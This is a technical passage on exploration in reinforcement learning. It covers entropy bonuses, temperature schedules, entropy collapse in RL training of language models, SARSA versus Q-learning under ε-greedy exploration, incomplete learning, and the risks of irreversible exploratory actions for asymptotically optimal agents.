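Churn has a different cause from the oscillation in the small examples, which depends on the policy changing its own data. When Schaul and colleagues continued training partly trained agents on data from a fixed policy, churn stayed high, as it did when they replaced the moving targets with observed returns. It fell sharply only when they froze most of the network, which made learning linear. They think the most likely cause is deep learning with noisy updates, in which a small batch of data changes the estimates for many unrelated states. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how these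 unintended changes in values alter the policy, which affects later value updates.

Churn and ε-greedy also explore different actions. Schaul and colleagues expect churn to favour actions whose estimates are close to the best, and to produce more consistent behaviour over several steps than independent random draws. This would help in games where a single bad action is fatal. But if an agent gets stuck where every action it rates highly is useless, churn is unlikely to get it out, whereas ε-greedy gives every action some chance.

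## Entropy bonuses and sampling temperature

An ε-greedy agent learns values and uses a separate rule to add random actions, whereas in policy-gradient methods the randomness is part of the learned policy. A softmax policy has an adjustable number z(s, a), called a logit, for each action in each state, and takes action a with probability proportional to exp(z(s, a)). Training raises the logits of actions that do better than average, so exploration fades even without a schedule.

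In the one-state problem, the good action earns 1 and the bad action earns 0. If the agent starts with equal logits and follows the exact gradient with step size 0.1, the probability of the bad action falls from 0.5 to about 0.0005 after 10,000 updates. A real agent has to estimate the gradient from the actions it samples, and it gets almost no evidence about an action it has nearly stopped taking. Designers therefore often add a bonus for randomness.

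### The entropy-regularised objective

The usual measure of randomness is entropy:

H(π(· | s)) = −Σ π(a | s) ln π(a | s), summing over all actions a.

Entropy is zero for a deterministic choice and ln m for a uniform choice among m actions. With two actions, it is 0.69 if they are equally likely and 0.33 if their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.

The entropy-regularised objective adds this quantity to the reward at every step, with weight τ:

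expected value of Σ γ^t [ r(s_t, a_t) + τ H(π(· | s_t)) ].

*Learning Skills to Navigate without a Master* (2021) notes that the objective with an entropy bonus becomes the standard objective as the bonus's weight, τ, goes to zero. The bonus is meant to make the agent less likely to get stuck in a local optimum.

With one state, we can solve for the best policy directly. Let p_a be the probability of action a and r_a its reward. We want to maximise

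Σ p_a r_a − τ Σ p_a ln p_a

subject to the probabilities summing to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot help, so the derivative r_a − τ(ln p_a + 1) must be the same for every action. Therefore ln p_a equals r_a/τ plus a constant, and

p_a is proportional to exp(r_a/τ).

With rewards of 1 and 0, a softmax policy chooses the better action with probability 0.88 at temperature τ = 0.5 and 0.99995 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.5, its expected reward is 0.88 and its entropy bonus is 0.18, for a total of 1.06. Always choosing the better action maximises reward but gives a lower total of 1, because it has no entropy bonus.

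This is the Boltzmann formula, but here it describes the policy the agent is trained to reach, whereas a Q-learner with a Boltzmann rule uses it only to choose actions while learning. In a problem with many states, Q-values that include future entropy bonuses replace the rewards in the formula. For the machine at τ = 2, the best regularised policy repairs a worn machine with probability 0.70, compared with 0.73 for a Boltzmann rule applied to the ordinary optimal values. The two actions are close in value when the machine is worn, so the agent can randomise there while losing little reward and collect a larger bonus, which makes the worn state slightly more attractive.

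A schedule for τ therefore changes the objective during training. As τ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the target moves from a policy that takes the worse action 12 per cent of the time to one that almost never does. If τ stops at 0.5, more training will not remove that 12 per cent. In tabular Q-learning, by contrast, ε affects only the data the agent collects, not the values it converges to.

People use "temperature" for τ and also for a setting that affects only sampling, which is written T here. The agent draws actions with probability proportional to exp(z(s, a)/T), so at T = 1 it follows the learned policy. If that policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, sampling at T = 2 changes them to 0.75 and 0.25. With continuous actions, such as motor torques, the agent can instead learn a deterministic action and add random noise to it.

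| Source of randomness | Setting | What a schedule changes |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | Weight τ | The policy that training aims for |
| Sampling temperature | T | The data, and also the gradient estimate unless the agent corrects for it |
| Noise added to actions | Standard deviation σ | The noisy policy whose return the agent improves |

### Tuning the temperature automatically

Soft actor-critic is a deep reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises the entropy-regularised objective. The right τ depends on the size of the rewards, and the policy's entropy can vary unpredictably as the agent improves. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) therefore lets the designer choose a minimum entropy rather than τ. The agent maximises reward subject to this minimum, and τ becomes the constraint's dual variable, which determines how heavily the constraint is weighted against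 reward.

Murphy gives the loss for τ as the average of −τ(ln π(a | s) + H̄), where H̄ is the target entropy. Its slope is the current entropy minus the target, so gradient descent gives

τ ← τ − η (H − H̄),

with step size η. The temperature falls while the policy is more random than the target and rises when it is less random. In the one-state example, a target of 0.365 leads to τ = 0.5. If we multiply the rewards by ten, τ settles at 5 and the policy is the same as before.

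*Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault Tolerant Flight Control* (2022) describes the aim as finding the lowest temperature that maintains the minimum entropy, since the agent should need less exploration as training goes on. But the minimum stays fixed, so it acts like a lower limit on ε. The exact finite-horizon solution has a separate policy, Q-function and temperature for each time step. The 2018 paper approximates this solution by dropping the time dependence, which gives a single stationary policy.

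### Switching off action noise

Engineers often train a controller with noise and then deploy it without noise. Training finds the best settings for the noisy controller, which may not be the best ones once the noise is gone. In *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024) studied how much this mismatch reduces the deployed controller's performance.

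Suppose the reward equals the action a up to a = 1 and then falls with slope 9, so the best action is 1. Overshooting loses nine times as much reward as undershooting by the same amount. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, the best average action is therefore 1 − 1.28σ, which overshoots 10 per cent of the time. With σ = 0.1, the agent learns to aim at 0.87. When the designers switch the noise off, it still takes 0.87 and loses 0.13 in reward at every step.

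Montenegro and colleagues prove that the loss from deploying the best noisy policy without its noise is at most

2L√d σ,

where d is the number of action dimensions and L measures how sensitive the return is to changes in the actions. Some problems have a loss of at least 0.28L√d σ, so the bound has the right form. To prove it, they treat the noisy policy as an average over non-stationary deterministic policies, each with its own fixed sequence of noise values.

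Making σ small reduces this loss but slows learning. The agent uses the way the return varies with the noise to decide how to change its parameters, and very small noise provides little information. For a fixed σ, getting within ξ of the best noisy policy takes on the order of 1/ξ³ samples. To get within ξ of the best deterministic policy, Montenegro and colleagues set σ in proportion to ξ, which raises the bound to 1/ξ⁷, or 1/ξ⁵ if the environment and policy are smooth enough. Halving ξ then requires 128 times as many samples, or 32 times in the smooth case, instead of eight. These results assume that every local optimum is nearly as good as the global one.

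They also hold σ fixed throughout each run, because the known guarantees no longer hold if the agent learns its own noise level. Their theorems therefore do not cover schedules that reduce σ during training, although a rate has been proven for decaying noise in linear-quadratic control. A follow-up, *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025), extends the approach to agents that must satisfy constraints, and again switches the noise off only at the end.

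### Entropy collapse in language models

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is a softmax over the vocabulary. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the finished answer to a maths or coding problem and gives a reward if it is correct. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

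During this training, the policy's entropy often falls almost to zero. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured this in 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, LLaMA and DeepSeek-Math families. They trained the models on maths and coding without an entropy bonus or a penalty for moving away from the original model. In runs of 2,400 gradient steps, 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the improvement in accuracy came in the first 200 steps.

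They found that accuracy R and average entropy per token H followed the curve

R = −a exp(H) + b,

where a and b depend on the model and training data. Suppose a is 20 points and b is 60. Accuracy is then 27 per cent at H = 0.5, 38 per cent at H = 0.1 and 40 per cent at H = 0, where it can rise no further. For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps and predicted the next 200 with an average error of 0.9 points in maths and 1.2 in coding. Three different training algorithms gave the same curve. They caution that it may not be universal, since other studies with different models or with off-policy data found different patterns.

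The fall in entropy has a simple explanation. If a token already has probability 0.9 and training raises it, the policy becomes less random. Raising a token from 0.1 to 0.2 has the opposite effect, and with two tokens entropy increases from 0.33 to 0.50. Cui and colleagues show that, for a softmax table, the change in entropy after one small update is about

−η × Cov( ln π(a | s), π(a | s) A(s, a) ),

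where A is the advantage and η the step size. Entropy falls when the tokens that lead to success are mostly ones the model already favours. In their experiments, this covariance stayed positive throughout training and was larger on easy prompts. A tiny share of tokens dominated it: the top 0.02 per cent had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 over all tokens.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the result as a feedback loop, in which a less random model finds fewer new solutions and so reinforces an even narrower set. Two other papers trace the collapse to particular tokens, and both explanations fit the covariance formula. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies tokens with positive advantages, and also finds that models with a more severe collapse are worse calibrated. *UloRL* (2025) narrows this to tokens in correct responses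 that the model already predicts with high probability. When its experiments excluded these tokens from training, entropy rose instead of falling.

### Keeping entropy up

An ordinary entropy bonus is hard to tune for a language model because the vocabulary is so large. In the earlier example with rewards of 1 and 0, τ = 0.1 gave the better of two actions a probability of 0.99995. If one good token competes with 99,999 useless ones, the good token's probability is only 0.18 at the same τ, but 0.9998 at τ = 0.05. Cui and colleagues found a similar sensitivity to the weight of the bonus. Weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable, but accuracy was no better than with other methods. A penalty for moving away from the original model also stabilised entropy but reduced accuracy.

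*DAPO* (2025) instead changes a safeguard called clipping. Training takes several gradient steps on each batch of responses. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20 per cent since the batch was sampled, clipping stops the update from pushing it up further. A token with probability 0.01 can therefore rise only to about 0.012, whereas one at 0.9 never reaches its limit of 1.08. DAPO raises the limit on increases to 28 per cent and leaves the limit on decreases at 20 per cent. If every batch took a token to its upper limit, going from 0.01 to 0.5 would take 16 batches instead of 22. Loosening the limit on decreases as well would let training push unlikely tokens towards zero.

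With this change, entropy stayed higher, and the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on AIME 2024, a maths competition, rose from 36 to 38 per cent. DAPO's full set of changes raised accuracy from 30 to 50 per cent, so asymmetric clipping accounts for a small part of the gain, at least in the order in which the experiment added the changes. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the general pattern in its title. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) used the asymmetric limits for prolonged training and reports that they helped retain entropy.

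Cui and colleagues compared this remedy with two of their own, which act only on tokens with very high covariance. Clip-Cov drops a random selection of these tokens from the update, and KL-Cov penalises changes to their probabilities. The table gives the average accuracy they report on seven maths benchmarks.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
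| GRPO with DAPO's upper limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

These averages differ by up to 1.3 points from the plain means of the seven published scores. Clip-Cov scores higher than KL-Cov on the plain means for the smaller model. Both methods beat GRPO on both measures.

Others have kept the entropy bonus but made it more selective. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses a mask to apply the bonus to only some choices, and reports better results than earlier entropy-based methods. Zhang and Yuan (2026) adapt the strength of the bonus during training and also report gains on maths benchmarks. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds an entropy term to each token's advantage but treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. The model then learns more from tokens where it was uncertain, without being directly rewarded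 for uncertainty.

### Temperature schedules for language models

A simpler method is to sample training responses at a higher temperature. According to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), earlier experiments found that this postpones entropy collapse but does not prevent it. One likely reason is that a fixed temperature has less effect as the policy sharpens. Sampling at T = 1.2 lowers a probability of 0.9 to 0.86, but lowers a probability of 0.999 only to 0.997.

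This suggests raising the temperature during training, the reverse of the usual schedule for ε. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) tested such a schedule, a linear rise from 0.9 to 1.5, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. This schedule and fixed temperatures of 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5 were controls for the paper's own method, which adjusts the temperature according to which temperatures have been producing good responses. That method beat the best fixed temperature by 1.9 per cent on single attempts and 1.7 per cent with eight attempts at each problem. Training took about the same time with every method, so extra computation does not explain the gain. However, the gain is small and comes from one small model trained for 200 steps.

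*Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (2025) warns that the best temperature early in training may not be the best later, so a short trial run is an unreliable way to choose it. It proposes sampling responses to each prompt at several temperatures at once, much as Ape-X runs actors with different values of ε.

Temperature can also vary within a response. *Let it Calm* (2025) samples token t at temperature

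max(1 + T_max − e^(t/d), T_min),

which starts at T_max, above 1, and falls as the response gets longer. The constant d sets the speed. This looks like a time-dependent policy, but the state contains all the text so far and therefore the token's position. For a fixed model and a fixed d, the policy is stationary. It becomes non-stationary because d changes over the course of training, to keep pace with responses that get longer.

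*Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) trains a second policy to choose the temperature for each token based on the model's internal state. It argues that a turning point in the reasoning may benefit from a high temperature, while a factual token needs a low one.

Sampling at any temperature other than 1 creates a mismatch if the update assumes the responses came from the policy at T = 1. For example, if there are two possible tokens and one has probability 0.1, sampling at T = 1.2 raises its probability to 0.138, so it needs an importance weight of 0.1/0.138, or 0.72. These weights multiply over a long response, so *Let it Calm* limits their size, which keeps training stable but leaves some bias.

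### Does higher entropy cause better results?

Cui and colleagues argue that models gain accuracy by losing entropy, so accuracy stops improving when entropy runs out. The curve they fit to the two quantities is weak evidence for this, because entropy falls while accuracy rises in an ordinary run, and a smooth curve will often fit two quantities that both change steadily over time. Their experiments with Clip-Cov and KL-Cov are better evidence, because these methods keep entropy up during training and accuracy improves. But the methods also change which tokens the model learns from, which may explain some of the improvement. The entropy bonus of 0.005 also kept entropy up, without a similar improvement in accuracy.

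Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, separated entropy from learning by giving each response a 50 per cent chance of a reward, whether or not it was correct. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model with and without clipping, with other settings unchanged. Entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it, but accuracy on a maths benchmark could improve either way. When they used harder training problems, accuracy fluctuated with little overall improvement. In another model, training without clipping raised accuracy from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent within 100 steps, before the gradients exploded at around step 150.

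Chen and colleagues conclude that entropy does not determine performance. They explain the gains by arguing that a strong model already puts most of its probability on correct answers, so concentrating it further can help, whereas a weak model may settle on wrong answers.

This result shows that higher entropy is neither always better nor always worse. It is weaker evidence about normal training, because entropy usually collapses due to the link between a token's probability and its advantage, and random rewards remove that link. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time still cannot discover the right one by sampling. Entropy is probably most useful as a warning sign. A very low value shows that exploration has nearly stopped, but raising entropy helps only if the extra variety includes better answers.

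### Training at one temperature and using another

Cui and colleagues trained at T = 1 but tested at T = 0.6 on some benchmarks and with greedy decoding on the rest. DAPO tested at T = 1 but sampled only from the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 0.7. In both cases, the tested policy differed from the trained one.

The effect depends on whether the model's most likely token is correct. Suppose an easy problem has 50 steps, and at each step the model gives the right token a probability of 0.98 and a single wrong token 0.02. A hard problem has one decisive step, where the right token has a probability of 0.3 and a wrong one has 0.7. The table shows the chance of success.

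| Sampling temperature | Easy problem | Hard problem, one attempt | Hard problem, at least one success in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Sampling at a low temperature removes occasional slips but makes consistent mistakes even more frequent. Changing the test temperature can therefore change which of two training methods scores higher, so a fair comparison should report results at several temperatures. A low test temperature also removes much of the randomness that a high-entropy method preserved, which can make the method look better on single attempts than its trained policy is.

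Removing the randomness can also hurt performance outside language models. In the earlier problem with two hidden states that look identical, an agent trained to choose A and B equally often has almost equal logits for them. If its designers switch to greedy action selection, its expected return falls from 0 to −9.

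## What an exploring agent can be said to optimise

Some agents keep exploring after training and others stop, and the best policy for one kind can be wrong for the other. Suppose each episode begins with a choice between two actions, Safe and Risky. Safe gives a reward of 8 and ends the episode. Risky gives no reward and leads to a second state, where one action gives 10, the other gives −10, and both end the episode. Rewards are not discounted within an episode.

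If the agent never explores, Risky is better because it leads to the action that pays 10. An ε-greedy agent picks the wrong action in the second state with probability ε/2, so that state is worth

10(1 − ε/2) − 10(ε/2) = 10 − 10ε.

Safe is therefore better when ε is above 0.2.

At ε = 0.3, SARSA learns that Risky is worth 7, so it prefers Safe, which is worth 8. Q-learning learns a value of 10 for Risky because its target assumes a greedy next action, so it prefers Risky. Each agent still chooses the other option 15 per cent of the time. The SARSA agent earns 0.85 × 8 + 0.15 × 7 = 7.85 per episode, and the Q-learning agent earns 0.85 × 7 + 0.15 × 8 = 7.15. But if the designers switch exploration off, Q-learning's policy earns 10 and SARSA's earns 8.

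| ε | Value of Risky | SARSA prefers | SARSA earns | Q-learning earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | Safe | 7.25 | 5.75 |
| 0.3 | 7 | Safe | 7.85 | 7.15 |
| 0.2 | 8 | either | 8 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 9 | Risky | 8.95 | 8.95 |
| 0 | 10 | Risky | 10 | 10 |

The table describes agents that have had time to learn the correct values for the given ε. If ε falls during training, the value of Risky rises while SARSA is still learning it, and the agent should change its preference when ε falls below 0.2.

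Whether it does so depends on the step size. Suppose ε falls linearly from 1 to 0 over 10,000 episodes and α is 1/n(s, a), which makes each estimate the average of all its past targets. The agent tries Risky about 2,500 times, mostly early in training, when it often follows Risky with the wrong action. Its final estimate for Risky is only about 3.3, so it keeps choosing Safe. Under a GLIE schedule, the agent would keep trying Risky as ε approached zero, and targets close to 10 would eventually outweigh the early ones.

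A constant step size lets the estimate follow its target much faster. Expected SARSA is a variant that averages over the possible next actions instead of using the one the agent takes. Its target here is exactly 10 − 10ε once its estimates of the payoffs in the second state are accurate. With α = 0.1, it switches to Risky about 100 episodes after ε passes 0.2.

### The best policy for an agent that must explore

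With a constant ε, SARSA converges to the best policy among those that explore at that rate. To prove this, Singh and colleagues describe a policy as a ranking of the actions in each state. The agent can choose the ranking, but ε fixes the probability of taking the action at each rank.

They then construct a modified MDP with the same states, in which choosing a ranking counts as a single action. Its reward is the average of the ordinary rewards, weighted by the probabilities that the ranking gives to the ordinary actions. Its transition probabilities are averages of the same kind. At ε = 0.3, the modified version of the example has these values:

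| State | Ranking | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 10 first | 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 10 = 7 |
| Second | −10 first | 0.15 × 10 − 0.85 × 10 = −7 |
| First | Safe first | 7.85 |
| First | Risky first | 7.15 |

The values for the first state assume the better ranking in the second. Since the modified problem is an ordinary MDP, it has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic. That policy ranks Safe first in the first state and the action that pays 10 first in the second, and SARSA learns the same rankings. With ten actions, each state would have about 3.6 million rankings, but the agent doesn't have to compare them all, because the best one lists the actions from highest to lowest value.

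Q-learning learns the ranking of actions that is best without exploration, which is not always the best ranking for an agent that explores. Singh and colleagues give an example with three states and γ = 0.9. In one state, moving right is worth 75.8 and moving left 74.9 if the agent never explores. If it explores on half its steps, moving left becomes the better action, worth 58.8 against 58.6 for moving right. The difference is small, but they note that it can be larger in other problems.

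The theorem covers any rule that gives each rank a fixed probability, so it does not cover Boltzmann exploration. A Boltzmann agent rarely chooses an action that pays −10 over one that pays 10, so in the example Safe becomes better only at temperatures above about 9.1.

In the modified MDP, random actions are effectively part of the environment, like a faulty control that sometimes ignores the agent's choice. Maximising reward in this MDP makes sense if the randomness will remain after training. However, SARSA accounts for the reward lost to random actions but not for what the agent could learn from them, and it does not choose ε. At ε = 0.3, the SARSA agent visits the second state in only 15 per cent of episodes, so it learns about that state more slowly than a Q-learning agent.

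Designers can instead separate the disturbances they expect after training from the exploration they use during it. In *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019) changed Q-learning's target to allow for an attacker who takes control with probability κ and chooses the worst action. In the example, the second state is then worth 10 − 20κ, so the agent learns to prefer Safe if κ is above 0.1, whatever its ε. The agent needs an estimate of κ but doesn't have to experience any attacks. Klima and colleagues prove that the value estimates converge to the optimum of a modified problem if κ is constant, and to the ordinary optimum if κ goes to zero.

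An agent with constant ε can explore at its final rate from the start of training. But Singh and colleagues call the arrangement "somewhat self-contradictory", because the agent explores forever while its learning rate falls to zero. With α = 1/n(s, a), the 100,000th update of an estimate removes only 1/100,000 of the remaining error.

### Judging the whole learning process

The modified MDP describes the policy that SARSA eventually reaches at constant ε, but not the reward it loses while learning. Several criteria measure performance during learning.

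An agent is optimal in the limit if its policy approaches the best one, however long that takes. The reward it collects over any finite period does not affect whether it meets this criterion. Regret is the total reward the agent loses while learning.

Discounting complicates the comparison because it gives early mistakes the most weight. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, point out that an agent can recover from its "youthful mistakes" when judged by average reward but not when judged by discounted reward. They therefore judge a discounted learner from the state it has reached, as if time restarted there. Their algorithm finds a policy that is nearly optimal from that state, with high probability, in a number of steps polynomial in the number of states, 1/(1 − γ), the largest reward, and the required accuracy and confidence.

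Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, evaluated the whole learning process by counting the states at which the agent is exploring rather than exploiting. The usual formal version counts the steps at which the agent's policy is worth at least ξ less than the best policy from its current state. Errors smaller than ξ do not count, however many there are.

These criteria can rank the same two agents differently. Suppose both agents already know the payoffs in the Safe/Risky problem, so further exploration only loses reward. One always uses ε = 0.02. The other acts at random in episodes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and greedily in the rest. A random episode earns 4 on average, which is 6 below the optimum.

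| Criterion | Constant ε = 0.02 | Random in episodes 1, 2, 4, 8, ... |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality in the limit | fails | fails, but optimal on average |
| Regret after a million episodes | 218,000 | 120 |
| Episodes with a loss above 0.5 | none | infinitely many |
| Discounted loss at γ = 0.99 | 22 | 38 |

The agent with constant ε has nearly 2,000 times as much regret, because it loses about 0.22 in every episode. But it does better on the other two measures of loss, since its errors are always small and the other agent makes most of its large errors early.

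Whether an agent counts as optimal also depends on when it decides to act randomly. Suppose it decides at the start of each episode t, with probability 1/t, to act randomly throughout that episode. This happens about 14 times in a million episodes, for a regret of about 86. Before each decision, however, its policy is worth only 6/t less than the optimum, so the agent is optimal in the limit and its expected loss exceeds 0.5 only in the first 11 episodes. If a similar number of random episodes were fixed in advance, the regret would be almost the same, but the agent would not be optimal in the limit and its expected loss would exceed 0.5 in every random episode.

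Bayesian discounted return is the expected discounted reward, averaged over the problems the agent considers possible. Given a prior and a value of γ, it is the only one of these criteria that determines how much exploration is worthwhile.

### Abandoning the better arm

A Bayes-optimal agent can permanently abandon the best action even if it starts by trying it. Suppose the new action in the earlier Bayesian example now gives a reward of 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise, while the familiar action still always gives 0.6 and γ is still 0.9. The agent considers it equally likely that this probability is 0.8 or 0.2. It should take the new action until failures outnumber successes, then switch to the familiar action forever. This policy has an expected discounted return of about 6.49, compared with 6 for always taking the familiar action.

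If the first try fails, the probability that the new arm is the good kind drops from 0.5 to 0.2. One more try would then lower the expected return by about 0.14, even counting the information it might provide. But if the new arm is the good kind, there is a one in four chance that failures outnumber successes at some point. From then on, the agent earns 0.6 per step instead of 0.8, so its regret grows linearly.

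A GLIE agent cannot do this, because it must keep trying every arm. Measured from the first step, however, an agent that follows the Bayes-optimal policy for 200 steps and then switches to any GLIE policy loses less than one hundred-millionth in discounted return. The conflict appears at step 201, when the agent has to decide whether to try the abandoned arm again. Measured from that step, trying it still lowers discounted return by 0.14, and a Bayes-optimal agent would never do it.

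Economists call this outcome incomplete learning. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, trace the question to Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*. Rothschild considered a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price and chooses from a finite set of prices, each of which acts like an arm of a bandit. He showed that a seller who maximises expected discounted profit may never learn the true demand. McLennan showed in 1984 that the same can happen when the seller can choose any price in a range.

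With a continuous range of prices, the seller can get stuck at a price where sales provide no information about demand. Harrison and colleagues give an example in which the probability of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. Both formulas give 0.5 at a price of 1, so whether a customer buys at that price is no evidence for either formula. Suppose the seller assigns probability 2/3 to the second formula and sets the price that maximises expected profit on the next sale. That price is exactly 1, so the seller's belief and price never change. The best price is 0.78 under the first formula and 1.33 under the second, so the seller loses 6 to 8 per cent of the possible profit on every customer.

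This seller is myopic, so the failure is less surprising than in Rothschild's case, where the seller fully accounts for the value of information. The failure is also easier to repair. A seller who always avoids prices at which the two formulas predict nearly the same demand learns exponentially fast which formula is correct. Harrison and colleagues prove that two modified versions of the myopic rule keep the total expected loss below a constant, however many customers arrive. They assume the seller knows that demand follows one of two formulas, which is far simpler than most real pricing problems.

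An agent can also stop exploring because it has waited too long for a reward. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider an action that always pays 0.5 and another that pays 0 before some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second action never paying. It considers an early start more likely than a late one, and assigns probability 1/4 to a start at step 0. With γ = 0.9, trying the second action at step 0 raises the normalised value (the discounted total multiplied by 1 − γ) from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever pay falls to 1/103. Another try then has a normalised value of at most 0.46, so the agent never returns to the action and will not find out if it starts paying at step 150.

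### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Some exploratory actions do permanent damage. Suppose we add a third action, Leap, to the first state, and the agent knows only that it can't earn more than 20 in any episode. In one possible world, Leap destroys the agent, which earns 0 in every later episode. In another, the agent earns 20 in every episode after it leaps. An agent that never leaps earns 10 per episode in both worlds.

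No agent can guarantee low regret in both worlds. If the probability that it ever leaps is p, its long-run average loss per episode is 10p in the first world and 10(1 − p) in the second, so at least one of these losses is 5 or more.

Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best policy from its current situation. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions for agents that may face any computable environment, meaning any that a program could simulate, including those that are not finite-state MDPs. Under strong asymptotic optimality, the difference between the agent's value and the optimal value goes to zero in every such environment. Under the weak version, only the average of this difference over time has to go to zero, so the agent can make infinitely many serious mistakes if they become rare enough.

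Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that both versions oddly count an agent as optimal once it enters a "hell" state it can't escape, because no other policy could do better there. Kakade's criterion also compares the agent with the best policy from its current state, so it counts no further errors after the agent is destroyed.

Even this lenient standard requires a lot of exploration. Suppose an opportunity appears only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With ε = 1/t, the probabilities of a random draw at those steps are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The agent therefore makes only two random draws at those steps on average, and may stop trying the opportunity before it has learned anything useful. Some environments reward only a long, unbroken sequence of actions, so Lattimore and Hutter's weakly optimal agent starts a burst of exploration at step t with probability 1/t and continues it for log t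 steps.

A weakly optimal agent exists for ordinary geometric discounting, where the agent's horizon stays the same length. If the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, there may be no such agent. To rule out a large distant reward, the agent would have to repeatedly explore, starting at some step t and continuing for about t more steps, which would take up too much of its life.

Lattimore and Hutter also proved that no strongly optimal agent exists for computable discount functions, but their proof covers only policies that choose a single action after each history. In 2019, *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* proved that the agent Inq is strongly optimal if its horizon is bounded. Inq explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn and goes to zero over time. It can therefore explore forever while its expected value approaches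 the optimum, like the earlier agent that acts randomly in episode t with probability 1/t.

Cohen and colleagues proved that strongly asymptotically optimal agents are dangerous to themselves. Suppose an agent has leapt n times and survived. Its experience is consistent with a world in which the next leap makes every later episode yield a reward of 20. If the agent never leaps again, it falls short of the optimum in that world by at least 10 per episode, so it is not asymptotically optimal. This holds for every n, so a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must leap infinitely often unless it becomes unable to. If each leap destroys it with probability 0.01, its chance of surviving 1,000 leaps is about 0.00004, and its chance of surviving forever is zero.

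Under the full theorem, any event that the agent could cause will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible, meaning roughly that the agent eventually has no recognisable opportunities to cause it. A similar result holds for weakly optimal agents, but only for events that they can cause on a fixed share of all steps. The proof assumes that the agent's value does not approach the maximum possible. If every episode already gave a reward of 20, the agent would have no reason to leap. Cohen and colleagues note that their conclusion holds even without this assumption for all the asymptotically optimal agents then known.

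When the event is the agent's destruction, Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer cause it "incapacitated". They argue that making it impossible for a capable real-world agent to destroy itself would also take away many of its other abilities. The theorem doesn't imply this, because it also covers harmless events. In the example, a designer can make destruction inaccessible by disabling Leap, and the agent can still earn 10 in every episode. The theorem therefore shows that the agent's own caution cannot protect it, but leaves open whether its designers can. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to that of parents, who try to ensure that a child's mistakes can lead to a broken arm but not a broken neck.

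The result also concerns infinite time and gives no rate, so an asymptotically optimal agent could take exploratory risks rarely enough to survive for a very long time. But it does show that a better exploration schedule alone cannot combine lasting safety with optimality in every computable environment.

The theorem does not apply to a Bayes-optimal agent, because such an agent is not asymptotically optimal. If it considers Leap too dangerous, it never leaps, even though it may miss a better world. Cohen and colleagues regard this as reasonable behaviour. The agent's safety depends on its prior, and a prior too optimistic about Leap could lead it to leap at once.

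### Safe exploration and mentors

Designers can weaken the guarantee or change who does the exploring. Some methods restrict the agent to actions that will probably let it return to its current state, which would rule out Leap if the agent already had evidence that Leap was irreversible. Others have the agent explore in a simulator, where being destroyed does no harm, or ask a person for help in unfamiliar situations.

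Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. It is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more from doing so, about the environment or the mentor's policy. When it does not defer, it takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward according to its beliefs. Because its prior contains a finite amount of uncertainty, it can gain only a finite amount of information, so the probability that it defers goes to zero.

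In the long run, Mentee provably does at least as well as its mentor would from the same situation. Suppose the mentor in the example chooses randomly between Safe and Risky, and between the two later actions, but never leaps. It would earn only 4 per episode. By watching the results, Mentee can learn to take Risky and then the action that pays 10.

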